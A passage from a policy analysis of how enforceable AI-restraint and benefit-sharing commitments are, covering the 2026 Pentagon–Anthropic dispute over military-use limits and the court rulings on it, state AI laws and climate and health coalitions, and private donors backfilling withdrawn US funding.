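Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A country that expected to share in "the long-term benefit of humanity" therefore could not sue Anthropic for failing to provide it. The safety commitments that AI companies made to governments at the May 2024 Seoul summit have no legal force either. The signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

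A foreign government could gain the right to sue by buying Anthropic stock through its sovereign wealth fund. The fund would need only $2 million of stock to meet the threshold for a suit over the balancing duty, and a single share to enforce a specific prohibition. However, it would be suing as an investor, and any remedy would normally go to the company.

A company might offer a foreign government stronger rights, such as a board seat or its own special share, but these would require the US government's consent. A federal committee reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can examine even a small stake that brings a board seat or access to technical secrets, and the president can block the deal.

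A contract is the most realistic way to get an enforceable right. A government could pay for several years of access to a model and have disputes arbitrated outside the United States, since courts in most countries will enforce an arbitration award. But a careful company would insist on an exception for cases where American law forbids it to fulfill the contract. A president could easily trigger that exception, as the administration's June 2026 order blocking two Anthropic models shows.

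A president acting alone cannot amend a company's certificate of incorporation or dismiss a trustee, but can penalize a company for keeping its promises, as the Pentagon did in early 2026 when Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude. Congress could override state corporation law for AI companies, or forbid them to keep a commitment to foreigners. A president who defied the courts would gain little extra power over most of these promises, because no court could have enforced them.

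## When the government presses a company to drop its limits

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on what the American military could do with its Claude models. The company refused, and the administration tried to cut it off from the whole federal government and from every military contractor. This is the most direct test so far of whether a company can keep a restraint that a president opposes. Anthropic kept its limits, but that did not stop the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere. Two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about the administration's punishment of the company.

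### Two clauses in a usage policy

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic argued that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions.

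Both limits were only promises in a contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic "is incapable of enforcing" the policy by technical means. The company cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on a military system. If officials had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

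The two clauses would also have done little to reassure foreign governments, because one protects only Americans and neither covers the cyberattacks that a rival might fear most.

### The ultimatum and the ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law sets the only limits, and the executive branch's own lawyers are the first to interpret it.

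At the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors. If the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

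The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
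|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
| Where Anthropic sued | The federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

### Who decides how the military uses AI

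The administration mainly argued that control of the military belongs to the public and its elected leaders. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, made a practical version of the same argument. He said the company had proposed in December that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would have little time to wait for an answer.

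Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic had a veto, because a supplier that helps its customer leave cannot stop the customer from acting. The government's argument is a good reason for letting the Pentagon choose a different company, but a poor one for forbidding an arms manufacturer to use Claude in its civilian business.

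Lin made much the same distinction. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction against the presidential ban, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

### The ruling in California

In her August judgment, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. A Pentagon memo had said that the company's risk level rose partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had also acted as though they did not believe Anthropic was dangerous. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

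Lin also found that the government had penalised Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond. She found that Hegseth had gone beyond Section 3252, which she read as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. The law also required him to consider milder measures, and he had shown no sign of doing so. The government conceded that no statute authorised his boycott.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She also called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

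### The ruling in Washington

Lin's decisions did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. That designation has remained in force since March, and on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend it. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supplies during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

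The same court upheld the designation in September by a 2-1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

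Lin had examined two similar incidents and found them much less alarming. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, but before the ban Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

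The legal disagreement is over whether a company's motive matters. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it, and read "manipulate" in a neutral dictionary sense that covers any skilful control. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court confused openly stated licence terms with hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own words weigh against the dictionary reading.

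Henderson's reading fits the rest of the definition better, because the verbs before "manipulate" describe sabotage, malicious changes and data extraction. But the phrase "any person" supports the majority's reading, since it is broader than "an adversary" in the older law.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship and acted only when the company refused a contract term. This convincingly explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains less well why the administration also tried to cut Anthropic off from customers with no connection to the military. However, the Washington case concerned only the narrower exclusion.

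Both rulings could survive on appeal because they concern different laws and partly different actions. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

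If the September ruling stands, any company that wants to keep limits on its AI faces a dilemma. Officials can easily break a limit without being seen if it exists only in a contract. Training the limit into the model would make it much harder to break, but under the majority's reading, the ability to enforce a limit is what makes the company a supply-chain risk. The foreclosure guarantee that Patell and Guest describe, an AI system that refuses certain tasks no matter who asks, could therefore give the Pentagon legal grounds to exclude its maker.

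### What other companies accepted

On the night of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Its terms allowed all lawful purposes, though OpenAI said they also ruled out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work a few days earlier. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion. However, a limit that depends on current law does give less protection than a separate prohibition, because it weakens whenever the law does.

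A restraint held by companies works only if every capable supplier holds it. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies could build a system the government wants, and that each has an 80% chance of refusing under pressure. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse is

0.8⁵ ≈ **33%**.

The real chance could be lower, because punishing one company frightens the others. Lin thought the administration wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her their members feared the same treatment.

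### Other federal levers

A hostile administration has several other ways to press an AI company.

| Lever | What an administration can do | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Require a company to accept government orders and fill them first | A supplier may reject orders for things it does not sell, or from buyers who refuse its usual terms |
| Export licences | Block sales or model access abroad | They do not control use inside the United States |
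| Procurement terms | Refuse to buy unless the company accepts a clause | The government may not use contracts to punish speech |
| Equity stakes | Seek shares or a veto in return for money or approval | The company must agree, and officials need legal authority to spend the money |
| Antitrust | Investigate, block a merger or seek a break-up | The government must prove harm to competition in court |

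The Defense Production Act is the government's most direct means of pressure, but no court has decided whether it can make an AI company remove its limits. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of its usual terms of sale. The government would reply that it wanted the same product with fewer conditions. That reply would be weaker if the limits were trained into the model, since the company would then have to make a new product. If no statute gave the president this power, *Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle. In that decision, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

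Export licences probably give the government more leverage in practice. Courts have little power to review licensing decisions, and AI companies earn a large part of their revenue abroad. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licences, although federal law forbids charging fees for licence applications. A company that has paid for its licence has little reason to challenge the fee in court.

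The government can also use its money to buy part of a company. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion it had already awarded the company under earlier programmes. An ordinary stake in Anthropic would give the government little control, because the founders can outvote the other shareholders. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would be far more useful to a president who wanted to veto a safety decision.

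Antitrust law punishes companies slowly, but it particularly threatens restraints that they adopt together, such as the limits on superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders have proposed. An agreement among competitors not to build better products can be illegal collusion, and good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected public safety. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. But the attorney general can end such an agreement, so the protection may not outlast the administration that granted it.

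### How far company limits would hold

A president acting alone has not made Anthropic drop its two limits. The company estimated in court that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, but Lin's injunction blocked most of them. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a very high valuation. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in. For a foreign government, it matters more that the Pentagon could use another company's model for whatever Anthropic had prohibited.

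Contracts and charters would be weaker still against a president with majorities in Congress. Congress could replace "an adversary" with "any person" in the 2010 law, or require AI companies that sell to the government to accept all lawful uses. It could also amend the Defense Production Act to cover limits trained into a model. Companies could still raise constitutional objections, but they would lose most of the statutory arguments that helped Anthropic in California. But if an earlier Congress had written the two limits into law, those limits would have bound the government whichever supplier it used.

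A president willing to defy the courts would not need Anthropic's consent, because the military can keep running the copies of Claude already on its systems. Such a president could also maintain the boycott without announcing it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could stop hiring those that continued to work with Anthropic.

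## Coalitions of US states and cities

A state can impose one rule on every AI company within its borders, whereas Anthropic's limits on military use bound only Anthropic. A president cannot repeal state laws or dismiss a governor. California matters most because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters there. Groups of states have tried to keep climate and health commitments after the federal government dropped them, which gives some evidence of how they might treat an AI pledge.

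### What a state may promise abroad

The Constitution forbids states to enter into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and its Compact Clause requires Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. Since 1893, however, the Supreme Court has applied the Compact Clause only to agreements that could increase the states' power at the expense of federal supremacy. A literal reading would threaten the more than 400 agreements between states and Canadian provinces. The Court developed its narrower test for agreements between states, but most experts think it also covers agreements with foreign governments, according to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program in *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec*.

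The greater danger is preemption, in which federal law or federal foreign policy displaces state law. The Supreme Court has struck down state laws as preempted even when Congress had not expressly forbidden them.

| Case | What the state did | Why it lost | An AI measure at similar risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) | Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their countries treated American heirs fairly and let their own citizens keep the money | State judges were passing judgement on foreign governments | Sharing computing power only with countries that state officials consider democratic |
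| *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) | Massachusetts refused to buy from companies that did business with Burma | Congress had given the president flexible power over sanctions | Boycotting companies that sell AI to a particular foreign army |
| *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) | California made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies | The president had negotiated a voluntary settlement with Germany and others | Requiring disclosures that a president has promised another country not to demand |

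*Garamendi* would help a hostile president most, because the federal policy in that case came from executive agreements that the Senate never approved. The Court set a limit five years later in *Medellín v. Texas*, holding that a president's memorandum could not by itself override state law. George W. Bush had ordered Texas to reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners so that the United States would comply with an international court's ruling.

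The rule against commandeering also gives states a defence against Congress. The federal government cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme or tell a state legislature which laws to pass. Congress could not, for example, make California's emergency office collect safety reports for a federal regulator. Congress can still override a state's AI law by regulating the companies itself, or by giving them a federal right to be free of state rules.

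### The California–Quebec carbon market

California and Quebec each cap greenhouse gas emissions and make companies hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. Since 2014, companies in either place have been able to use allowances issued by the other. In October 2019, while Trump was taking the United States out of the Paris agreement, his administration sued to end the link.

Judge William Shubb rejected the first two claims in March 2020. He held that the agreement was not a treaty in the constitutional sense because it created no military alliance, shared government or general trading privileges (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2020). He also held that it was not a compact, because neither side's programme depended on the other's, membership was open to any region, and the joint body that ran the technical systems had no power to regulate. California had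 changed its rules more than five times without consulting Quebec, and was "free to withdraw at any time".

The government replied that leaving was unrealistic because so much money now depended on the market. Shubb accepted that leaving might be costly but considered this legally irrelevant. By his reasoning, states can make a promise last through an agreement that is legally easy to leave but would be expensive to abandon.

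In July, Shubb's second *Memorandum and Order* (2020) dismissed the claim that the programme was preempted. He wrote that a state law conflicts with foreign policy only if that policy is clear and definite, and that Trump's wish to negotiate a better climate deal was not. California lost one part of the argument, because its legislature had said it wanted to encourage other countries to act and Shubb found that an international carbon market went beyond a state's traditional responsibilities. But the government also had to prove that the programme interfered with diplomacy, and it had no evidence. In *Crosby*, by contrast, allies had complained, and Japan and the European Union had begun a trade case.

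No higher court reviewed these rulings. The Trump administration appealed, but the parties dropped the appeal in April 2021, after Biden took office, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California*. A lawyer writing on JD Supra thought Shubb was right but "wouldn't bet that the Supreme Court will agree".

An AI agreement modelled on this one could let California and a foreign government such as Britain's exchange incident reports and recognise each other's safety tests. Each government would put its duties in its own law and remain free to leave. California would be wise to justify the agreement as protection for its own residents, because presenting it as a way to keep an abandoned national pledge would help the federal government's case. A later treaty or federal statute could also override the agreement, as California conceded in the Quebec case.

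The carbon market linking California and Québec has so far survived both Trump administrations. In a 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state climate laws (The Daily Climate, *Trump moves to block state climate rules and lawsuits*). That September, California extended its programme to 2045 (The Center Square, *Washington state another step closer to linking to CA-Quebec carbon market*, 2025). Washington state signed an agreement to join on 25 June 2026, and officials expect the three-way market to open in 2027 (ICAP, *Washington, California, and Québec sign agreement to link carbon markets*). Ontario is the only partner to have left, and it did so because of its own politics. It joined in January 2018, elected a new government in June and withdrew within weeks.

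### What the climate coalitions achieved

The governors of California, New York and Washington founded the U.S. Climate Alliance in 2017, after Trump announced that he would withdraw the US from the Paris agreement. By March 2026 it had 24 governors. A saved copy of the U.S. Climate Alliance home page from that month puts their states' share of the national economy at 57%. *Alliance Governors Spotlight Action to Slash Climate Pollution, Energy Costs* (2026), a press release from the same month, rounds it to about 60%. America Is All In, launched in 2021, adds cities, companies and universities, and claims to represent about three-quarters of the economy. These shares measure the economies of the places where members are located, not how much anyone there has agreed to do.

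Emissions are a better measure. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2025), using an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, reported that by 2023 member states had cut their emissions to 24% below the 2005 level, against a target of 26% by 2025. Other states had cut theirs by 16%. The Alliance credits its members with driving faster reductions, but the comparison starts twelve years before the Alliance existed, and states that already favoured climate policy were the most likely to join. The figures therefore don't establish that membership caused the larger cuts.

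The coalition also did not keep the country on course to meet its climate targets. Rhodium Group estimates that US emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025, which left them 18% below the 2005 level. No other major economy had such a dramatic increase that year, according to a United Nations report covered in *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (Hersher, 2026). Some members are also behind on their own targets. *CT greenhouse gas emissions are down, but not by enough* (Pennello, 2026) reports that Connecticut will probably miss its 2030 target.

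Biden had promised other countries that the United States would cut emissions to at least 50% below the 2005 level by 2030. The Alliance's figures imply that its members produced about 42% of emissions in 2005. If the remaining states stayed 16% below their own 2005 level, members would have to cut theirs by 97% to keep that promise:

(0.42 × 97%) + (0.58 × 16%) ≈ **50%**.

Because so many leading developers are in California, that state alone could impose an AI restraint on much of the industry, at least until companies moved.

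The administration has also made progress harder to measure. Environmentalists had to file a freedom of information request to get the 2023 national emissions data from the Environmental Protection Agency. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026 Technical Appendix* (2026) explains that analysts used a substitute inventory from the University of Maryland for later figures. States that promised to keep AI companies within a limit would face the same problem if they relied on federal laboratories to test the models.

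### Public health alliances

States formed similar groups in 2025 after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed every member of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington began issuing joint vaccine recommendations that September, northeastern states set up their own group, and 15 governors launched a national alliance in October. California also changed its law so that the insurers it regulates must cover the vaccines the state recommends, whatever federal officials advise.

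The alliances replaced federal advice within weeks, but they cannot easily replace federal money or authority. A federal programme buys vaccines for about half of American children, and federal law prevents states from regulating the health plans that many large employers fund themselves. The alliances' effect on vaccination rates will be hard to measure because so many other things affect those rates.

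California also joined the World Health Organization's outbreak alert network in January 2026, a day after the federal government said its withdrawal from the organisation had taken effect. The network accepts institutions as well as countries, so California could join as a state. It gets warnings of new outbreaks, but it has no vote in the organisation and does not pay the unpaid American dues. An international network of AI safety institutes could admit a state agency on similar terms.

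### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on the most advanced AI models. Both now apply mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ calculations.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety policy | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | Much the same |
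| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

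These laws therefore add little to what companies have chosen to promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer could admit in its published framework that it does almost nothing about a risk and still comply. SB 53 also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the law doesn't protect a foreign government worried about American military AI.

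A state could go further and ban the development of a particular system. If the danger was an accident or a stolen model, the state would have a good argument that it was protecting its residents. A ban on weapons meant for the Pentagon would almost certainly fail, because states may not obstruct the federal government's own operations.

### The fight over preemption

Congress twice declined to override state AI laws in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from Trump's tax bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed in December. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

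The first result was a case against Colorado, whose law required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined on 24 April. The intervention was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. By then the Commerce Department had missed its March deadline for the list, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

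Colorado's attorney general reportedly agreed to suspend the law before it was due to take effect in June (FindKnowDo, *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*). So the threat of litigation can be enough to stop enforcement, even though an executive order does not displace state law. But the case is weak evidence about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither dictates what a model's answers should be. The Justice Department had apparently not sued over either by early December 2026.

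In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal rules for frontier developers and barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban would cover state restraints on building dangerous systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

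Anthropic's position shows how much depends on the wording of a federal bill. In June the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

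The states were in a better position in early December. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, none of the three main federal proposals (FRONTIER, MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act) would override stronger state laws. Congress had not passed any of them.

### The objection to fifty foreign policies

In the Quebec case, the US government argued that letting states run their own foreign policy for "their own narrow interests" was "anathema to our system of government" and would weaken the country in negotiations, according to the complaint quoted in the Climate Litigation Database. Former diplomats replied in a brief described by Crowell & Moring that, in their experience, a non-binding agreement with Quebec did not interfere with American diplomacy.

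The objection is more serious for AI. A rival country that could not get a concession from the federal government might seek it from California by offering the state's companies access to its market. And if California's rules governed most of the leading developers, Americans in the other 49 states would live under a policy they had no vote on.

The best reply to the objection that states are making foreign policy is that Congress can override a state's rules whenever it can agree on a national one. Until then, a state that regulates companies on its own territory is doing what states normally do, even if foreigners benefit. This argument doesn't hold for promises about military systems, sanctions or how to treat a particular foreign government. States should not make such promises, and the courts would probably stop them.

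### How far state promises would hold

For restraint pledges, state limits on what private companies may build or release hold up well against a president acting alone, who would need a court to strike them down. But a state could not stop the Pentagon from using AI, and it has no say over war or secret programmes. An administration can also put financial pressure on states. According to a complaint by Massachusetts and other states, the Trump administration announced in October 2025 that it was cutting nearly $8 billion from energy projects in sixteen states. All sixteen had voted for Kamala Harris over Trump in 2024.

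A president with majorities in Congress could remove state restraints with a single law. In 2025 Congress revoked the federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle standards, through a procedure that needs only 51 Senate votes. The Justice Department sued over the state's remaining limits in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Sues California Over Car Emissions Rules* (2026). State AI laws do not depend on a federal waiver, so overriding them would normally take 60 Senate votes.

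State benefit-sharing pledges have different weaknesses. A state can spend its own money on training foreign engineers or give foreign universities time on a public computer, such as the one New York's universities share through the Empire AI programme. A president alone could not cancel that spending, but could refuse the engineers' visas or restrict the exports involved, and with Congress's help could forbid the sharing altogether. States also have far less to give than the federal government, and most must balance their budgets every year. They cannot replace federal aid or issue the export licences that a partner needs for its own chips.

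State promises are unusually resistant to a president who defies the courts, because state officials and state judges can keep enforcing them. Such a president could still withhold federal money that a judge had ordered released, or encourage companies to ignore state law.

A foreign partner has little recourse if a state breaks its promise. Under Monaco v. Mississippi (1934), a foreign government cannot sue a state in federal court without the state's consent. A new governor and legislature can also abandon the promise, as a new government did in Ontario. A city's promise is weaker still, because the state can usually overrule the city.

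## Private donors replacing withdrawn US money

Backfilling means that private or foreign donors pay for what the US government has stopped funding. A US state can pay to train some foreign engineers but cannot replace a federal aid budget, while some Americans are rich enough to replace parts of one. In the 1920s, rich Americans were already paying for international work that their government would not support.

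A donor can fund a budget line, hire experts whom the government has dismissed, or keep a programme going until another funder takes over. But a donor cannot cast the American vote in an international body, take over a US treaty obligation, issue an export licence, or stop the armed forces from using a weapon. Donor funding therefore suits benefit-sharing pledges. For a restraint pledge, a donor could at most pay outsiders to monitor whether the government was keeping its word, and those outsiders would not have access to secret programmes.

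### Paying for the League and the United Nations

Although the United States never joined the League of Nations, the Rockefeller Foundation gave the League's Health Organization at least $2 million between 1922 and 1937. In 1924 it supplied 92% of the budget of the service that tracked epidemics. Member governments set their contributions one year at a time, while the foundation usually committed itself for three to five years, so its money was easier to plan around.

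The foundation also helped the League find staff. It recommended Edgar Sydenstricker, a statistician at the US Public Health Service, who took leave from his government job to run the League's epidemic service. The foundation worked against American policy by funding a League bureau in Singapore when Washington wanted a rival office in Paris to collect the world's health data. By the end of the 1920s the US government had come to support the League's health work. But the United States still had no vote in the League, and a foundation could not supply the military backing that the League lacked when Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931.

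Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, paid to settle a dispute over American dues to the United Nations. By 2000 the United States was about $1 billion behind, and an American law made repayment depend on a cut in the country's share of the UN's regular budget. USINFO (2000), a US government news service, reported that the other members agreed that December to lower this share from 25% to 22%, and the American share of peacekeeping costs from about 31% to 27%. Turner helped close the deal by offering $34 million to cover the first year's shortfall in the regular budget, according to USINFO.

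Turner gave the money to the US government, which made an extra payment that the UN credited to other members, as Global Policy Forum explains. UN News' *Annan welcomes US approval of $582 million payment to UN* (2001) puts Turner's contribution at just over $31 million and reports that Congress authorised $582 million of the arrears. That is almost $19 of public money for each dollar from Turner, but his gift was not the only reason Congress acted. The House had held up the payment for months and approved it two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US needed allies. A hostile administration could also have blocked the arrangement by refusing Turner's money.

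### Bloomberg and the UN climate secretariat

In June 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris agreement, Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire and former mayor of New York, promised to make up the roughly $15 million that the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) stood to lose (Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mike Bloomberg doubles down to ensure America will fulfill the Paris Agreement*). The secretariat organises the annual climate talks and reviews countries' reports on their emissions. The United States had committed $15 million for 2018 and 2019 but was expected to pay only $5 million. According to Bloomberg Philanthropies, Bloomberg gave $10 million over the two years, which covered the full expected shortfall.

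Bloomberg repeated the promise in January 2025, this time with other American funders. They also pledged to meet the country's reporting commitments, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *UN Special Envoy Michael R. Bloomberg Announces Effort*. During Trump's first term, Bloomberg paid for annual reports on what American states, cities and companies were doing about emissions. Such reports are useful to other governments but do not commit the federal government to anything.

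Governments meeting in Bonn in June 2025 set the UNFCCC secretariat's core budget for the next two years and assigned 22% of the contributions to the United States, which did not attend, ThePrint reported. Bloomberg had promised to pay that share but had no vote on it. That November, the head of the secretariat, Simon Stiell, announced that Bloomberg would fill the gap in the core budget, according to Table.Media's *UNFCCC budget* (2025).

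Bloomberg's money may pay for much of the same work, but it has not reduced what the US government owes. UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026) lists an American debt of €15.4 million, of which almost €8.5 million is for 2026. It records $12.05 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies separately, in a fund for voluntary contributions. UNFCCC figures show the same debt at the end of June.

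This separation helps anyone who hopes a later president will resume paying. The Biden administration cleared the arrears from Trump's first term with a single $3.3 million payment in 2024, according to Climate Home News' *After Trump's pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap*. Bloomberg was replacing little of the climate pledge, according to the same article. The United States had provided about $11 billion in climate finance to other countries in 2024, roughly 900 times Bloomberg's 2026 gift, and nobody had offered to cover that.

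### After USAID closed

In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the administration had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID. Former employees of the agency set up Project Resource Optimization (PRO), which listed cancelled projects that saved lives cheaply and could restart quickly, then looked for donors. By autumn 2025 it had helped to raise about $110 million for some 80 projects. USAID had managed about $35 billion a year, so the rescue amounted to

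$110 million ÷ $35 billion ≈ **0.3%**

of one year's budget. It was about 1.4% of the roughly $8 billion in foreign aid that Congress cancelled in July 2025 alone. Other donors gave separately. GiveWell, which recommends charities on the basis of cost-effectiveness, directed tens of millions of dollars to programmes affected by the cuts. Even if all private donors together had raised ten times PRO's total, they would have covered only about 3% of the agency's budget.

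PRO's criteria favoured fairly small, self-contained projects backed by good evidence, such as treatment for malnourished children. Donors were much less able to take over national supplies of HIV drugs or large shipments of emergency food. They did save some shared data, with the Gates Foundation providing about $25 million to finish household health surveys that USAID had funded and that many poor countries use to estimate child mortality.

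PRO's total covers projects that found a donor, but doesn't measure how many people would have died without the grants. The government also restored some of the awards it had cancelled, so a few rescued projects might have survived anyway. Many grants paid for only some months of work and had lasting use only if another funder then took over.

### Objections to backfilling

A government may find it easier to stop paying if it knows that someone else will pay. Bloomberg's first promise may have had this effect. Nine months later, in March 2018, Congress gave the climate secretariat $3 million, down from about $7.5 million a year (Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael R. Bloomberg provides funding for UN Climate Change Secretariat*). But Trump had already proposed steep cuts to international programmes, so Congress might have reduced the sum anyway. Biden's later repayment and the American government's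 gradual acceptance of the League's health work suggest that private money does not always displace public money. Donors can lower the risk by leaving the government's debt on the books and setting an end date for their gifts.

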